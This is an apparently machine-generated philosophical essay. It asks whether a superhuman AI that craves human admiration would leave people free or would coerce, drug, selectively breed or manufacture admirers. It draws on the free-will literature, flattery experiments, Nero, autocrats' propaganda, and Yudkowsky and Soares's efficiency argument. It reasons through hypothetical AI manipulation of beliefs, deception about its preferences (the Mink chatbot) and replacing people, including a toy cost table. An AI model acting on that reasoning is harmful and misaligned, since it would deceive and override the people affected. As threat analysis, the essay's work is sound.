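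It is harder to say what "freely given" means once the threats are gone. Maria chooses whether to defer to the agent, but if Brennan and Pettit are right, nobody chooses to admire, so her admiration can't be free in the sense that she chose it. It might be her own in another sense, if she reached it by looking at the agent and applying her own standards. We would then need to explain what makes standards someone's own.

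The crude drug is an easy case, because it makes Maria adore the agent whatever the agent does. She would still rate it 10 if it began missing tumours. But the agent could do something cleverer and alter her so that she no longer minds boring company, which had kept her rating at 6. She would then sincerely rate it 10, but would drop to 3 if it started missing tumours. Her admiration now depends on how good the agent is, so the premise about people who would have praised a worse agent just as much no longer describes her, or at least not entirely.

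Lena is born two centuries later. By then the agent has been choosing which embryos to implant, picking those that will grow into people who care about diagnostic skill and don't mind being bored. Nobody has ever altered Lena, her standards have never changed, and she gives the agent a 10. She can criticise it or leave, but she doesn't want to do either.

Philosophers have long discussed people like Lena to work out whether anyone could be free if determinism were true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could be free as long as they act in the right way, for example by responding to reasons and acting on desires they endorse. Incompatibilists deny this. One way to attack compatibilism is to describe a person who meets all the compatibilist's conditions but whom someone else has engineered to act as they do.

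In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom compares four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, and would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to. In the first case, neuroscientists steer his states of mind with a radio-like device as he deliberates. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, but did not intervene afterward. In the third, his household and community trained him that way when he was too young to resist. In the last, he had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case and finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

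If we replace murder with admiration, the series becomes a list of things an agent might do. The steered Plum resembles a Maria whose dose the agent adjusts every day, and the programmed Plum resembles Lena. The trained Plum resembles a child whom the agent has taught, and the ordinary Plum is anyone who has ever admired anyone. Pereboom is asking about blame, which is not quite the question here, since nobody would blame Lena for liking the agent. But if we can't draw a line between these cases, a superhuman agent could use his argument to excuse itself, reasoning that Maria's original 6 was no freer than her drugged 10, so the drug took nothing from her.

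That would be a bad inference, because Pereboom's conclusion is about whether people deserve blame or praise in a basic sense. Even if nobody deserves either, the old Maria would have changed her mind on hearing about a missed tumour, and the drugged Maria won't.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), comes even closer to Lena. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the laws of nature and the present state of the world, she works out which zygote will bring it about, and assembles it atom by atom in a woman's body. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who, after deliberating, brings about the event. Diana never interferes again. Bernie grew from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. The argument says that Ernie isn't free and that Bernie doesn't differ from him in any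 important way, so Bernie isn't free either. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion, and takes no side on whether determinism rules out freedom.

Some compatibilists dispute that manipulation removes responsibility. Michael McKenna, replying to Pereboom in 2008, suggests starting with the ordinary Plum and working back to the manipulated one. It is not obvious that the ordinary Plum lacks responsibility, and if nothing relevant changes between the cases, it is not obvious that the manipulated Plum lacks it either. Harry Frankfurt held that a person who stands wholeheartedly behind a desire is responsible for acting on it, even if a manipulator put it there. On Frankfurt's view, the altered Maria's admiration may be as much her own as her old attitude was, and Lena's certainly would be.

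Others think that history matters. In an earlier book, *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines a dean who has two philosophers. Ann became devoted to her work through her own long efforts, while Beth is talented but has other interests. The dean has Beth brainwashed overnight until her values match Ann's. Although the two women are now alike in the relevant ways, Mele denies that Beth is autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. The same objection applies to what the agent did to Maria. It is much less clear that it applies to what the agent did for Lena's arrival, because an embryo has no values to override and no judgment to bypass.

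John Martin Fischer makes that point more or less directly in a 2011 reply to the zygote argument. If an ordinary couple had conceived the same child with no plan for him, he would have lived exactly the same life. Fischer doubts that the intentions of whoever created the child, which have no further effect on him, could determine whether he is responsible thirty years later.

If Fischer is right, the agent can have free admirers by breeding them. Anyone who objects to this on grounds of freedom must deny that Ernie and Bernie are equally free, and hold that it matters whether another mind chose a person's attitudes for its own purposes. That is a respectable view, and many people's first reaction to Diana, but it has trouble accounting for parents, who also shape their children's attitudes partly for their own purposes.

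### What makes upbringing different

Parents, schools and churches shape whom children admire, often on purpose. Even the young hunter in the camp learned whom to admire by watching who already had an audience. If being shaped by others made admiration worthless, nobody would ever have had prestige.

Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* makes the boldest claim on this. He writes that a free person chooses himself in the world he is born into, "whatever this may be", though he doesn't choose that world. The Albigensians, a persecuted medieval sect in what is now southern France, had no heavy artillery against the crusaders, but Sartre thinks it absurd to call this a lack, since they made their plans in a world where artillery had no place. By the same reasoning, Lena's never having minded a bore is not a lack. If freedom requires only this, an agent that demanded free admirers could be satisfied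 with any population it chose to breed. Sartre later gave up the view that people can always remake themselves so freely. Gibson dates the clearest change to Sartre's 1952 book on Jean Genet, from which point Sartre accepted that a person's projects gain inertia the longer that person pursues them.

Simone de Beauvoir was less impressed by this kind of freedom. In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), she writes that some people live like children in a world that others have set up for them, and can use their freedom only inside it. Her examples are slaves who have not become aware of their slavery, and women in many civilisations who have had to live by laws and customs that men made. Lena would be another example, because she uses her judgment every day, but only within limits that the agent set before she was born and that favour the agent.

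Still, Maria didn't draw her own limits either. Her childhood differs from Lena's mostly in degree. Several people brought Maria up, and they disagreed with one another. Few of them were trying to make her admire *them*, and none could have predicted what she would think of an AI doctor at forty. The agent could imitate much of this, for example by surrounding Lena with quarrelling teachers, chosen so that the quarrels came out in its favour. But it couldn't control the result and still leave a real chance that she would end up thinking badly of it.

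That chance matters even if Lena is completely free. Suppose there are 1,000 embryos the agent might implant, of which 600 would grow into people who admire it. If it picks 100 by lot, about 60 of the adults will admire it, and it will learn something about how it strikes people. If it picks 100 from the 600, all of them will admire it, and it will learn nothing, since it knew the answer when it chose them. Each of these people would have been the same if she had been picked by lot. So each may admire the agent freely, by Fischer's standards or anyone's, and the agent would still learn nothing from their unanimous admiration.

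For an agent that wants a verdict, breeding admirers is as useless as threatening them, however the dispute about free will is settled. But an agent that merely wants free admirers could breed them if Frankfurt or Fischer is right. Designers would therefore be wise not to make people's safety depend on that dispute.

### What the agent would have to value

An agent that cares about a verdict in this sense would also have to accept not knowing the verdict in advance. Sartre's lover fails to do this because he can't bear that the beloved might stop loving him. An agent with the same trouble could start by wanting Maria's honest opinion and gradually come to manage it for reassurance.

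The agent would have to want the verdict of humans in particular, because if it wanted only a fair hearing, it could build its own judges. They could be cleverer than Maria and free to loathe it, and the agent could choose their designs at random to avoid favouring itself. Such judges might satisfy Aristotle's honour-seekers better than any living human could, since they would be wise and would know the agent well. The argument about coercion gives the agent no reason to keep Maria when it could have these judges. A lover wants a particular woman to love him, and an equally free stranger is no substitute. The agent would need a similar attachment to the people who already exist.

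It would also matter how many people's opinions the agent wanted. An agent that cared only about the best thousand judges could leave them free and treat everyone else as the master treats the slave. Kojève mentions the extreme case of a person who wants recognition from everyone else. An agent like that would lose a judge whose recognition it wants if it silenced the colleague who found the misfiled mistakes, or any of the other eight billion people.

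Sartre later described a relationship that meets some of these conditions. Holmes and Daniel contrast his account of lovers with his account of writers and readers in *What is Literature?*, where the writer needs readers to finish the work by imagining it and can't do this for them. Sartre calls this a "pact of generosity", in which each side counts on the other's freedom. Holmes and Daniel argue that human relations in general can be like this, and that Sartre was wrong to make conflict the rule. Gibson also thinks that love can value the other person's freedom, and traces the capacity for it to a mother's loving attention in infancy, which an engineer could not easily copy.

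The writer is a more hopeful model for the agent than the master or the lover, because he wants something that only a free reader can give. But he has to think that readers are worth writing for. Kojève's master could get real recognition only from someone he already respected, and the same is true of the agent. If it thinks Maria's judgment counts, and that she isn't there for it to adjust, it has a reason not to drug the water supply whether or not it wants her admiration.

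## Checking how people who seek admiration treat insincere praise and captive audiences

If people wanted admiration only as evidence of their merit, they would gain nothing from praise they knew to be empty, and rulers would see no point in ordering applause. Psychologists have tested how people respond to empty praise, and many rulers have ordered applause. Most of this evidence counts against the argument that coercing admiration defeats its purpose.

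### Praise that people know is empty

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people cooperate with a computer on a task. The computer gave some people sincere praise, others flattery, and the rest neutral feedback. The people who got flattery knew that the compliments did not depend on how well they had done. Even so, they were in a better mood afterwards than the people who got neutral feedback, liked the computer more, and thought they had done the task better. They responded much as the people who got sincere praise did.

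The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it would probably have missed any difference between sincere and empty praise smaller than about one standard deviation. People may also have become less easily flattered by computers since 1997. The study belongs to a line of research on the theory that people treat computers as social beings, and Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, thinks the theory no longer holds for those machines.

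Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found something similar with a human flatterer whose motive was obvious. In their study, as described by their university, HKUST (2010), participants read a leaflet in which a department store complimented their fashion sense. Some had five seconds to answer each question about the store, and others had no time limit. The people in a hurry thought much better of the leaflet and found the store more sincere. Apparently people like a compliment at first, but less so when they have time to think about why someone gave it.

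People's discounting of insincere flattery doesn't last. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately, which is close to chance, and by 80% of those who decided three days later. Hearing that the store had high prices and a narrow range of clothes lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their automatic one. However, people who had first been made to feel good about themselves, by writing about one of their own good qualities, did not respond to the flattery. Smith might have expected this, as he thought that anxious poets crave praise and confident mathematicians can do without it. The samples were probably modest, and HKUST reports that one of the studies used 55 students.

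*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on how language models flatter their users, reports that researchers on praise commonly hold that it benefits people only if they think they deserve it. That is compatible with these results if people can enjoy praise without benefiting from it. The paper also notes that users generally don't suspect an AI of praising them for strategic reasons, which may be why people accept flattery from a computer so readily.

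These people all received praise from a machine or a shop, whereas the superhuman agent would receive it from people. The results apply to the agent only if its prestige drive works like a human one. Suppose it does, and Maria, whose honest rating is still 6, tells the agent every morning that it is a 10 because it has frightened her. The agent would know that her praise wasn't evidence of her real opinion, but it might still enjoy the praise, and it would then have a reason to keep frightening her.

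Still, the participants in these experiments had not asked for the compliments. Enjoying unexpected praise from a computer is different from hiring people to clap, which most of us would find rather humiliating.

### The same words from a person and from a machine

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and got a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected, without being prompted, that the writer had used AI.

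In the first study the gap was 0.34 standard deviations. If we took one person at random from each group, the one who believed the writer was human would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer AI model and found a gap of 0.47. The average empathy rating was still high with the AI label, at about 8.5 out of 10, compared with about 9.2 with the human label.

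Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that people rated a reply nearly the same under either label when it only showed that the writer understood their feelings. The discount appeared when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care. Many participants also preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an AI reply at once. Some waited just to have a human read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

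Fogg and Nass's participants did not seem to mind that the praise was empty, while Rubin and colleagues' participants did mind that the sympathy came from a machine. One explanation is that "you did that well" is a claim about the listener, which could be true whoever makes it, whereas "I feel for you" is a claim about the speaker, which is false if the speaker feels nothing. Maria's admiration involves both kinds of claim, because she thinks the agent is good at diagnosis and is also impressed by it. An agent with human tastes might put up with worthless assessments and still want somebody to be impressed. That would not protect Maria, because the agent could make her extremely impressed by drugging her.

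Rubin's results could also mean that people simply like attention from their own kind. This would be worse for the agent's admirers, because humans are not its kind. An agent that had copied the taste faithfully might value the good opinion of other AIs and discount human admiration. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also finds that people rate an AI's wording as more empathic than human wording when they don't know the source. An audience the agent built for itself could probably express admiration better than humans do, and the agent's only reason to discount that admiration would be knowing that it had built the audience.

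### Leaders who attract flattery and leaders who want to be liked

Powerful people get empty praise without asking for it. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) used surveys of American chief executives, their senior colleagues and board members from 2001 to 2007, and found that chief executives with higher status than the people around them received more flattery and agreement. This makes sense, because a junior person has more to gain from the favour of someone important. The flattered chief executives became overconfident and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly.

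The flattery seems to have hurt the executives. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports that heavily flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs. Survey data can't rule out every other explanation, but the finding fits the leaflet experiment, where people who had time to think knew what the store was doing. Experienced executives presumably know that subordinates flatter bosses, but it affected them anyway.

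A superhuman agent would attract far more flattery than any chief executive. If it decides which hospitals get new equipment, Maria has a reason to tell it that it is wonderful, even if it never threatens her. No board could dismiss it if the praise made it overconfident. And an agent that sincerely wanted earned admiration would have trouble knowing how much of the praise it heard was earned, unless it could tell whether people like Maria meant what they said.

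The psychologist Jon Maner and his colleagues compare leaders who mainly want dominance with leaders who mainly want prestige. In one experiment, participants who thought they were leading a group assigned a subordinate who was particularly gifted with words to either a verbal task or a maths task. Kellogg Insight's *How to Be a Good Boss* (2016) reports that leaders who wanted dominance and thought their position was shaky were much more likely to choose the maths task, where the subordinate could not outshine them. Leaders who wanted prestige chose the verbal task, which was better for the group.

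*To Lead or to Be Liked* (Case, Bae and Maner, 2018) reports that when a decision is public and the best choice is unpopular, prestige-oriented leaders tend to go against their own judgement and choose what their followers prefer. If the followers won't find out, the same leaders choose what they think is best for the group. According to Kellogg Insight, they also soften criticism that people need to hear.

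Prestige-oriented leaders change their public behaviour to be liked, even at their group's expense. But in private they did what they thought was right, so approval can't have been all they wanted. The leaders in these studies could choose only between a good decision and a popular one, and could not make their followers like the good decision. A superhuman agent might be able to, either by explaining the decision better or by changing the followers.

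Maner's *Dominance and Prestige* reviews other experiments in which dominance-oriented leaders hid information from their groups, demoted talented members and kept subordinates from making friends with one another. These leaders stopped putting themselves first when the experimenters assured them their power was safe. Prestige-oriented leaders generally did none of this, even when their power was at risk, and encouraged friendships among subordinates.

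People who seek prestige fear negative evaluation more than others do. *The precautious nature of prestige* (2021) reports two pilot studies and five experiments, with 1,667 participants in all, in which prestige-oriented leaders became especially alert to subtle signs of disapproval when their relationships were at stake. A superhuman agent could secure its power permanently, but it couldn't secure a human admirer's good opinion while the admirer was free to change their mind. An agent with this kind of anxiety would therefore stay anxious for as long as it left its admirers free.

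### Nero on stage

The emperor Nero, who ruled Rome from 54 to 68, wanted people to admire his singing and could have almost any of them killed. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Nero, 18–25* that Nero trained like a professional, lying on his back with a sheet of lead on his chest and giving up fruit to protect his voice, which was weak and husky. He liked to quote a Greek proverb that music nobody hears is worth nothing.

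Nero first performed for friendly audiences. According to Tacitus, in *The Annals*, he formed a company of strong young knights called the Augustani, who applauded day and night and described his voice and appearance in terms suited to a god. Some did it out of frivolity and others because they hoped for promotion. Burrus, who commanded the imperial guard, attended one of these performances and "grieved and yet applauded". Tacitus says Nero chose Naples, a rather Greek city, for his first public performance because he didn't dare to start in Rome. The audience included his entourage and some detachments of soldiers.

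Some visiting Alexandrians at Naples clapped in rhythm, and Nero liked it so much that he recruited more than 5,000 young men to learn their styles of applause, which had names like "the bees" and "the roof-tiles". He paid the leaders 400,000 sesterces each, at a time when an ordinary legionary earned 900 a year.

Nobody could leave the theatre while Nero sang. Suetonius passes on stories of women who gave birth in their seats, and of men so worn out from clapping that they jumped off the wall or pretended to be dead to be carried out. Tacitus writes that at the games of 65, soldiers stood among the seats and hit visitors from country towns who did not know how to clap properly. Staying away was even more dangerous, because agents, some of them hidden, noted who had come and whether they looked cheerful. The future emperor Vespasian got into serious trouble for closing his eyes.

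Suetonius also describes Nero as a very nervous contestant, which seems at odds with the picture so far of a man who wanted the signs of admiration and didn't care how he got them. Nero spoke humbly to the judges before he sang, and when they stayed silent he suspected them of disliking him. To obey the rules, he would not clear his throat and wiped the sweat off his face with his arm. When he dropped a sceptre during a tragedy, he was terrified that the judges would disqualify him, until his accompanist swore that nobody had noticed. He tried to win his rivals over, slandered them behind their backs and bribed the best of them. At Olympia he fell out of his chariot and failed to finish the race, but received the crown anyway. When he left Greece, he gave the judges Roman citizenship and a lot of money.

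Before the games of 65, the Senate tried to avoid a scandal by offering Nero the singing prize in advance. He wanted more than the prize, so he refused it and said that he would compete on equal terms and trust the judges. He then knelt to await their verdict with what Tacitus calls "a feigned look of trepidation".

If Nero feigned his fear of losing, he knew that the contest was a sham and was acting for the crowd. If Suetonius is right and the fear was real, Nero was afraid of losing even though no judge would have dared to rule against him. He scrupulously kept to the forms of a fair contest while making sure that he won. Sartre's lover similarly wants the beloved to choose him freely and be unable to stop. An agent with the same desire might give its admirers ballots, critics and open competitions, but arrange them all so that it always came out on top.

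Nero's agents also checked that spectators looked happy, evidently because someone at court knew how easily people could clap without meaning it. When the provincial governor Vindex rebelled in 68 and called Nero a bad lyre player, ancient sources report that Nero resented the taunt more than almost anything else in Vindex's proclamations. Fourteen years of applause had not settled for him whether he played well. An emperor can force people to clap and smile, but he can't control their opinions. A superhuman agent that was still unsatisfied with forced applause and smiles could go further and change those opinions directly.

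We should not rely too heavily on the details, because the sources on Nero are very hostile. According to Dickinson College Commentaries, an online commentary on Tacitus, even the relatively restrained Tacitus portrays him as a murderous pervert. The two historians also disagree about what happened at Naples. Suetonius says an earthquake shook the theatre while Nero went on singing, but Tacitus says the theatre collapsed after everybody had left.

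### Applause without belief

Burrus was doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is publicly expressing a view one does not hold because of social or political pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh which side they want to win, their reputation, and the satisfaction of saying what they think. One voice rarely decides which side wins, so the choice is usually between reputation and honesty, and people under a frightening ruler protect their reputation.

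Kuran's earlier article on the revolutions of 1989, *Now Out of Never* (1991), shows how misleading the resulting praise can be. He imagines ten people who differ in how much company they need before they will oppose the government openly. One will do it alone. Two need 20% of the population to be protesting already. The others need 30%, 40% and so on up to 80%, except for one loyalist who would need 100%. The lone protester makes up 10% of the population, which isn't enough for anyone else, so the government seems to have 90% support. Now suppose that one of the people who needed 20% becomes slightly angrier and needs only 10%. She joins, bringing the total to 20%, so the next person joins too, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and apparent support has dropped from 90% to 10%. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether they had expected their own peaceful revolution a year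 earlier, about three-quarters said that it had completely surprised them.

A ruler can't easily tell when this is about to happen to him. The more he frightens people, the less he knows what they think of him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma.

Some rulers don't seem to mind insincere praise. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen studied the cult of the Syrian president Hafez al-Assad. The regime officially called him the country's premier pharmacist, among other things. Syrians behaved *as if* they revered him and joked about it in private. Wedeen argues that the regime gained a good deal from this without needing anybody to believe the praise. Repeating an obvious absurdity in public shows that a person will obey, and makes it a little harder for their neighbours to refuse.

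Xavier Márquez, who also studies political cults, distinguishes between cults that work as propaganda, by changing what people believe, and cults that work as rituals, in which taking part is what matters. He also describes what he calls flattery inflation. If officials show their loyalty by praising the leader, and everyone already calls him great, an ambitious official has to call him a genius, and then everyone else has to catch up. The leader may not have asked for any of it. The display isn't always hollow, since chanting in a crowd can be exciting, and people may come to feel some of what they are acting out. Tacitus says of Nero's city audience that you might have thought them joyful, "and perhaps they were joyful".

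Political cults are weaker evidence about prestige-seekers than they look. Assad could do without sincere admiration because he wanted obedience, and public displays of admiration were an easy way to get and check it. He was running a dominance hierarchy, though he used the language of prestige. Nero is a better comparison because singing didn't strengthen his hold on power and probably weakened it.

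### From fear to managed information

Most dictators now rely less on that kind of theatre. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that rulers have largely replaced mass terror with manipulation of information. The newer autocrat tries to convince the public that he is competent. He buys or silences the educated minority who can see that he isn't, hides whatever violence he still uses, and holds elections that he makes sure he wins. Guriev and Treisman also compared leaders' speeches and found that newer autocrats talk about economic performance, while older ones used language meant to frighten people.

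*Spin Dictators* (2022) sorted rulers by, among other things, how many opponents they killed or jailed and whether they tolerated some opposition parties and critical media. Among dictators who took power in the 1970s, about 60% ruled mainly through fear and 13% mainly through spin. Among those who took power in the 2000s, fewer than 10% ruled mainly through fear and 53% mainly through spin. The rest were mixed cases.

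Guriev and Treisman give a practical explanation for this, though it could also suggest that rulers would rather be liked than feared. As populations become better educated and economies more connected to the rest of the world, open terror does a ruler more harm, and popularity protects him well enough. If terror becomes the better option again, rulers go back to it. Vladimir Putin, one of the main examples of a spin dictator, began jailing people for criticising the war after he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

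Putin's approval ratings in Russia had been above 80%, but nobody could be sure whether people meant it. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter tried to find out with a list experiment, which measures sensitive opinions without making anyone reveal theirs. The researchers show a random half of the sample the names of three politicians and ask only how many of them each person supports. The other half see the same names plus Putin's. If the first half supported 1.1 politicians on average and the second half 1.9, the difference of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of people support Putin, though the researchers wouldn't know which ones.

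The early 2015 surveys put his support at about 80%, within 10 percentage points of the figure from asking people directly. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of the approval was sincere.

*Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), their later paper, is more cautious. They repeated the method between late 2020 and mid-2022, and at face value the results suggested that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls showed. But the method also underestimated support for politicians whom people had no reason to lie about, whom they had added as a placebo test. People seem to lose count or grow careless when a list gets longer. The gap could therefore come from Russians' fear or from the technique, and the data don't show how much comes from each. The same flaw would have made the 2015 figure slightly too low, which doesn't weaken the earlier conclusion.

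Even if all of the 80% were sincere, a list experiment can show only whether people say what they think, not why they think it. A Russian who gets most of his news from state television may sincerely admire Putin for the same reason that Maria admired an agent that had sent 40 of its mistakes to another hospital. His admiration would still be induced by what he is shown. Guriev and Treisman's rulers are the closest historical example of an agent that manages what its admirers see, and for many of them this worked for decades.

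### What carries over to a superhuman agent

Rulers force people to praise them mostly because it helps them stay in power. When everyone applauds, each would-be rebel thinks he is alone, and officials can see who is obedient. A superhuman agent would not need praise for either purpose, because no coalition of humans could overthrow it. Assad's Syria is therefore a poor guide to how such an agent would behave.

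The same independence removes a reason that human rulers have to behave well. A spin dictator has rivals, and has to keep living standards tolerable or pay for more and more propaganda, so his popularity is usually at least partly earned. Nero fell when provincial governors and his own guard turned against him. The chief executives in Park and colleagues' study answered to boards. A superhuman agent would face no comparable check that could reveal it had misjudged its audience or punish it for holding that audience captive.

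Rulers also can't read or alter minds directly. Burrus could grieve while he clapped, and Syrians could make their jokes at home. A superhuman agent might know from Maria's voice that her 10 was really a 6. That would end the dictator's dilemma, but it isn't obvious whether it would help her. Seeing that its threats had changed only what she said, the agent might stop threatening her and try to be less boring. It might equally alter her mind until she meant the 10. The shift from terror to spin is discouraging here, because rulers who could shape what people believed relied less on controlling what they said, and seem to have had no scruples about the change. But those rulers wanted power, so we can't tell how many of them would have objected if they had wanted an honest verdict.

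The absolute rulers were also an unusual sample of humanity, since people have often schemed or killed to reach that kind of power. An engineer choosing an agent's motives would not have to start from someone like that. The participants in the laboratory experiments are closer to ordinary people, and their preferences are probably the better guide to an agent that copied an ordinary human's drive for approval. They could tell sincere regard from insincere and preferred the sincere kind, but not by much. In Zhao's study, participants rated the machine's sympathy 8.5 out of 10 and the supposedly human version 9.2. An agent that valued induced and earned admiration in roughly that proportion would spend only about 8% more resources to get the earned kind. Ratings on a ten-point scale are a crude measure of what something is worth, and empathy is not admiration. But a preference of that size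 would keep Maria free only if earning her admiration took the agent hardly more resources than inducing it.

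## Comparing the cost of earning, forcing, breeding and manufacturing admirers

If an agent only slightly prefers earned admiration, people's freedom depends on how many more resources it takes to earn admiration than to induce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the difference to be huge. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. One step in the argument is that, whatever such an AI wants, free and flourishing people will hardly ever be the most efficient way to get it.

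### Symmetry, chickens and Mink

The book's website sets out this step in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, which argues against the common hope that an AI with some attractive taste, such as a love of truth or art, would look after humans because they supply what it likes. Yudkowsky and Soares test the idea with symmetry, which people aren't sentimental about. Humans are symmetrical and make many symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange the atoms in human bodies and whole cities into something more symmetrical.

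Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI likes a peculiar kind of symmetry that makes humans amazing specimens. It would still have no reason to keep the people who are alive now, because it could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones. It also wouldn't let the clones wander about, since storing them would take fewer resources and let it keep more of them.

Something like this has happened to chickens. Farmers still need hens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, but the cheapest way to get the most eggs is to keep the hens in miserable conditions. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster and meat chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Cattle farmers decide which animals mate, and several start-ups are trying to make beef without the cow. Some people pressure farms to treat chickens better, but they do it because they care about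 chickens, not because they want cheap eggs.

An agent that wants admiration starts out like the egg farmer, because at first only people can supply admiration. The agent could then force them, breed them and finally do without them, as farmers have done or are trying to do with livestock.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example closer to prestige, a chatbot called Mink that a company trains to delight its users. They expect Mink to end up preferring artificial conversation partners to real users. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that, on their reasoning, training gives a mind tastes that only roughly match what the trainer wanted. Evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and humans came out craving ice cream and Doritos. Scene Wiki's *mink* quotes a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who adds that Mink would lie about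 its tastes "even if it really wants perfect optimized partners". So Mink's charm now tells its users little about what it would do once it could build something it liked better.

Neither of the book's critics discussed here denies that keeping people caged takes fewer resources than giving them good lives. Kraus thinks nobody knows yet how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intend. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that the most capable systems learn from human writing, and that their motives have not been especially alien when they have acted against people's interests. If she is right, an AI might also pick up some human decency. That would be consistent with the efficiency argument, which allows that an AI could treat people well if it cared about them at least a little.

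An agent that wants the honest verdict of free people is a partial exception, because it can't replace them with anything else. But it could still cut back on everything that an honest verdict doesn't require. A court can confine a jury to a cheap hotel for a month and still get a good verdict. Similarly, the agent could give Maria a small room and a stack of diagnoses to judge, and tell her truthfully that she may leave whenever she likes. How much this protects her depends on whether she has anywhere decent to go, and the agent may own every place she could move to.

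### A model with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how strongly the agent would have to dislike induced admiration before it left people free. The agent has a budget of 1,000,000. It scores each method by multiplying the number of admirers the budget would produce by how intensely each one admires it, and then by a discount factor, *d*, which is the value to the agent of a unit of that kind of admiration relative to a unit of earned admiration. If *d* is 1, the agent values induced and earned admiration equally, and if *d* is 0, induced admiration is worthless to it.

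If each free person costs 600 and six in ten come to admire the agent, each free admirer costs 1,000, because the agent also has to support the people it fails to impress. A forced admirer costs 200 but produces half as much admiration as a free one. A bred admirer costs 400 and admires the agent four times as intensely as a free one. An engineered admirer costs 10 and admires it ten times as intensely as a free one.

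| Method | Cost per admirer | Number of admirers | Intensity | Score | Free admirers do better if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | n/a |
| Forced | 200 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 × *d* | 0.4 |
| Bred | 400 | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 × *d* | 0.1 |
| Engineered | 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 × *d* | 0.001 |

An agent that values every kind of induced admiration at a fifth of the earned kind would score 500 by forcing people and 1,000 by leaving them free, so it would not use force. But it would score 200,000 with engineered admirers, so it would replace people with them. A moderate distaste for induced admiration is enough to rule out force, but only an extreme one rules out manufacture. People in the sympathy experiments rated the machine's sympathy about nine-tenths as highly as the supposedly human sympathy, and an agent with a *d* of 0.9 would score lower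 by leaving its admirers free than by any other method.

The thresholds depend on these numbers, but technology would probably lower the last one. Artificial minds could keep getting cheaper to build and more capable of adulation, whereas Maria will always need food and somewhere to live, and a human brain can only admire something so much. If engineered admirers cost 1 each instead of 10, the agent would have to value their admiration at less than a ten-thousandth of hers to still prefer Maria.

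### When force pays

Most labour in history has involved the threat of force, although force does badly in the table. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, try to explain when it is profitable. In their model, an employer meets a worker who has no savings. He decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favour him and anything else that makes refusing him worse for her. At the same time, he offers her a contract with wages and punishments that depend on whether the work succeeds. If she refuses, she gets the life she could have had elsewhere, minus the harm the guns do to her as she escapes. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work is more likely to succeed.

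Suppose a worker's life elsewhere is worth 10 to her, and her employer's guns reduce that by 4, so she will now accept a contract worth 6. The employer can cut her bonus for success by 4 and make the punishment for failure worse by 4 without changing her incentive to work hard. But he saves money only when she succeeds, because he pays no bonus when she fails. If she succeeds 80% of the time, the guns save him 3.2 on average, and if she succeeds 20% of the time, they save him 0.8. Guns that cost 2 are therefore worth buying only in the first case.

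So employers use the most force where they want the most effort. It also follows that more productive employers coerce more, and that workers are worse off with them. In free labour markets, economists usually find that workers are better off with more productive employers. A prestige-seeker that could get a great deal of satisfaction from a little human admiration would be a very productive employer in this sense.

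Good alternatives protect workers because it costs an employer more to force hard work from someone who could live well elsewhere. The employer therefore settles for less effort and buys fewer guns. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, reports a similar idea about rebel armies. He and Bernd Beber argue that able people know they have good options and run away if coerced, so groups can trick or threaten only the less able into fighting. An agent that held its admirers by ordinary force might likewise keep those whose opinions were worth least.

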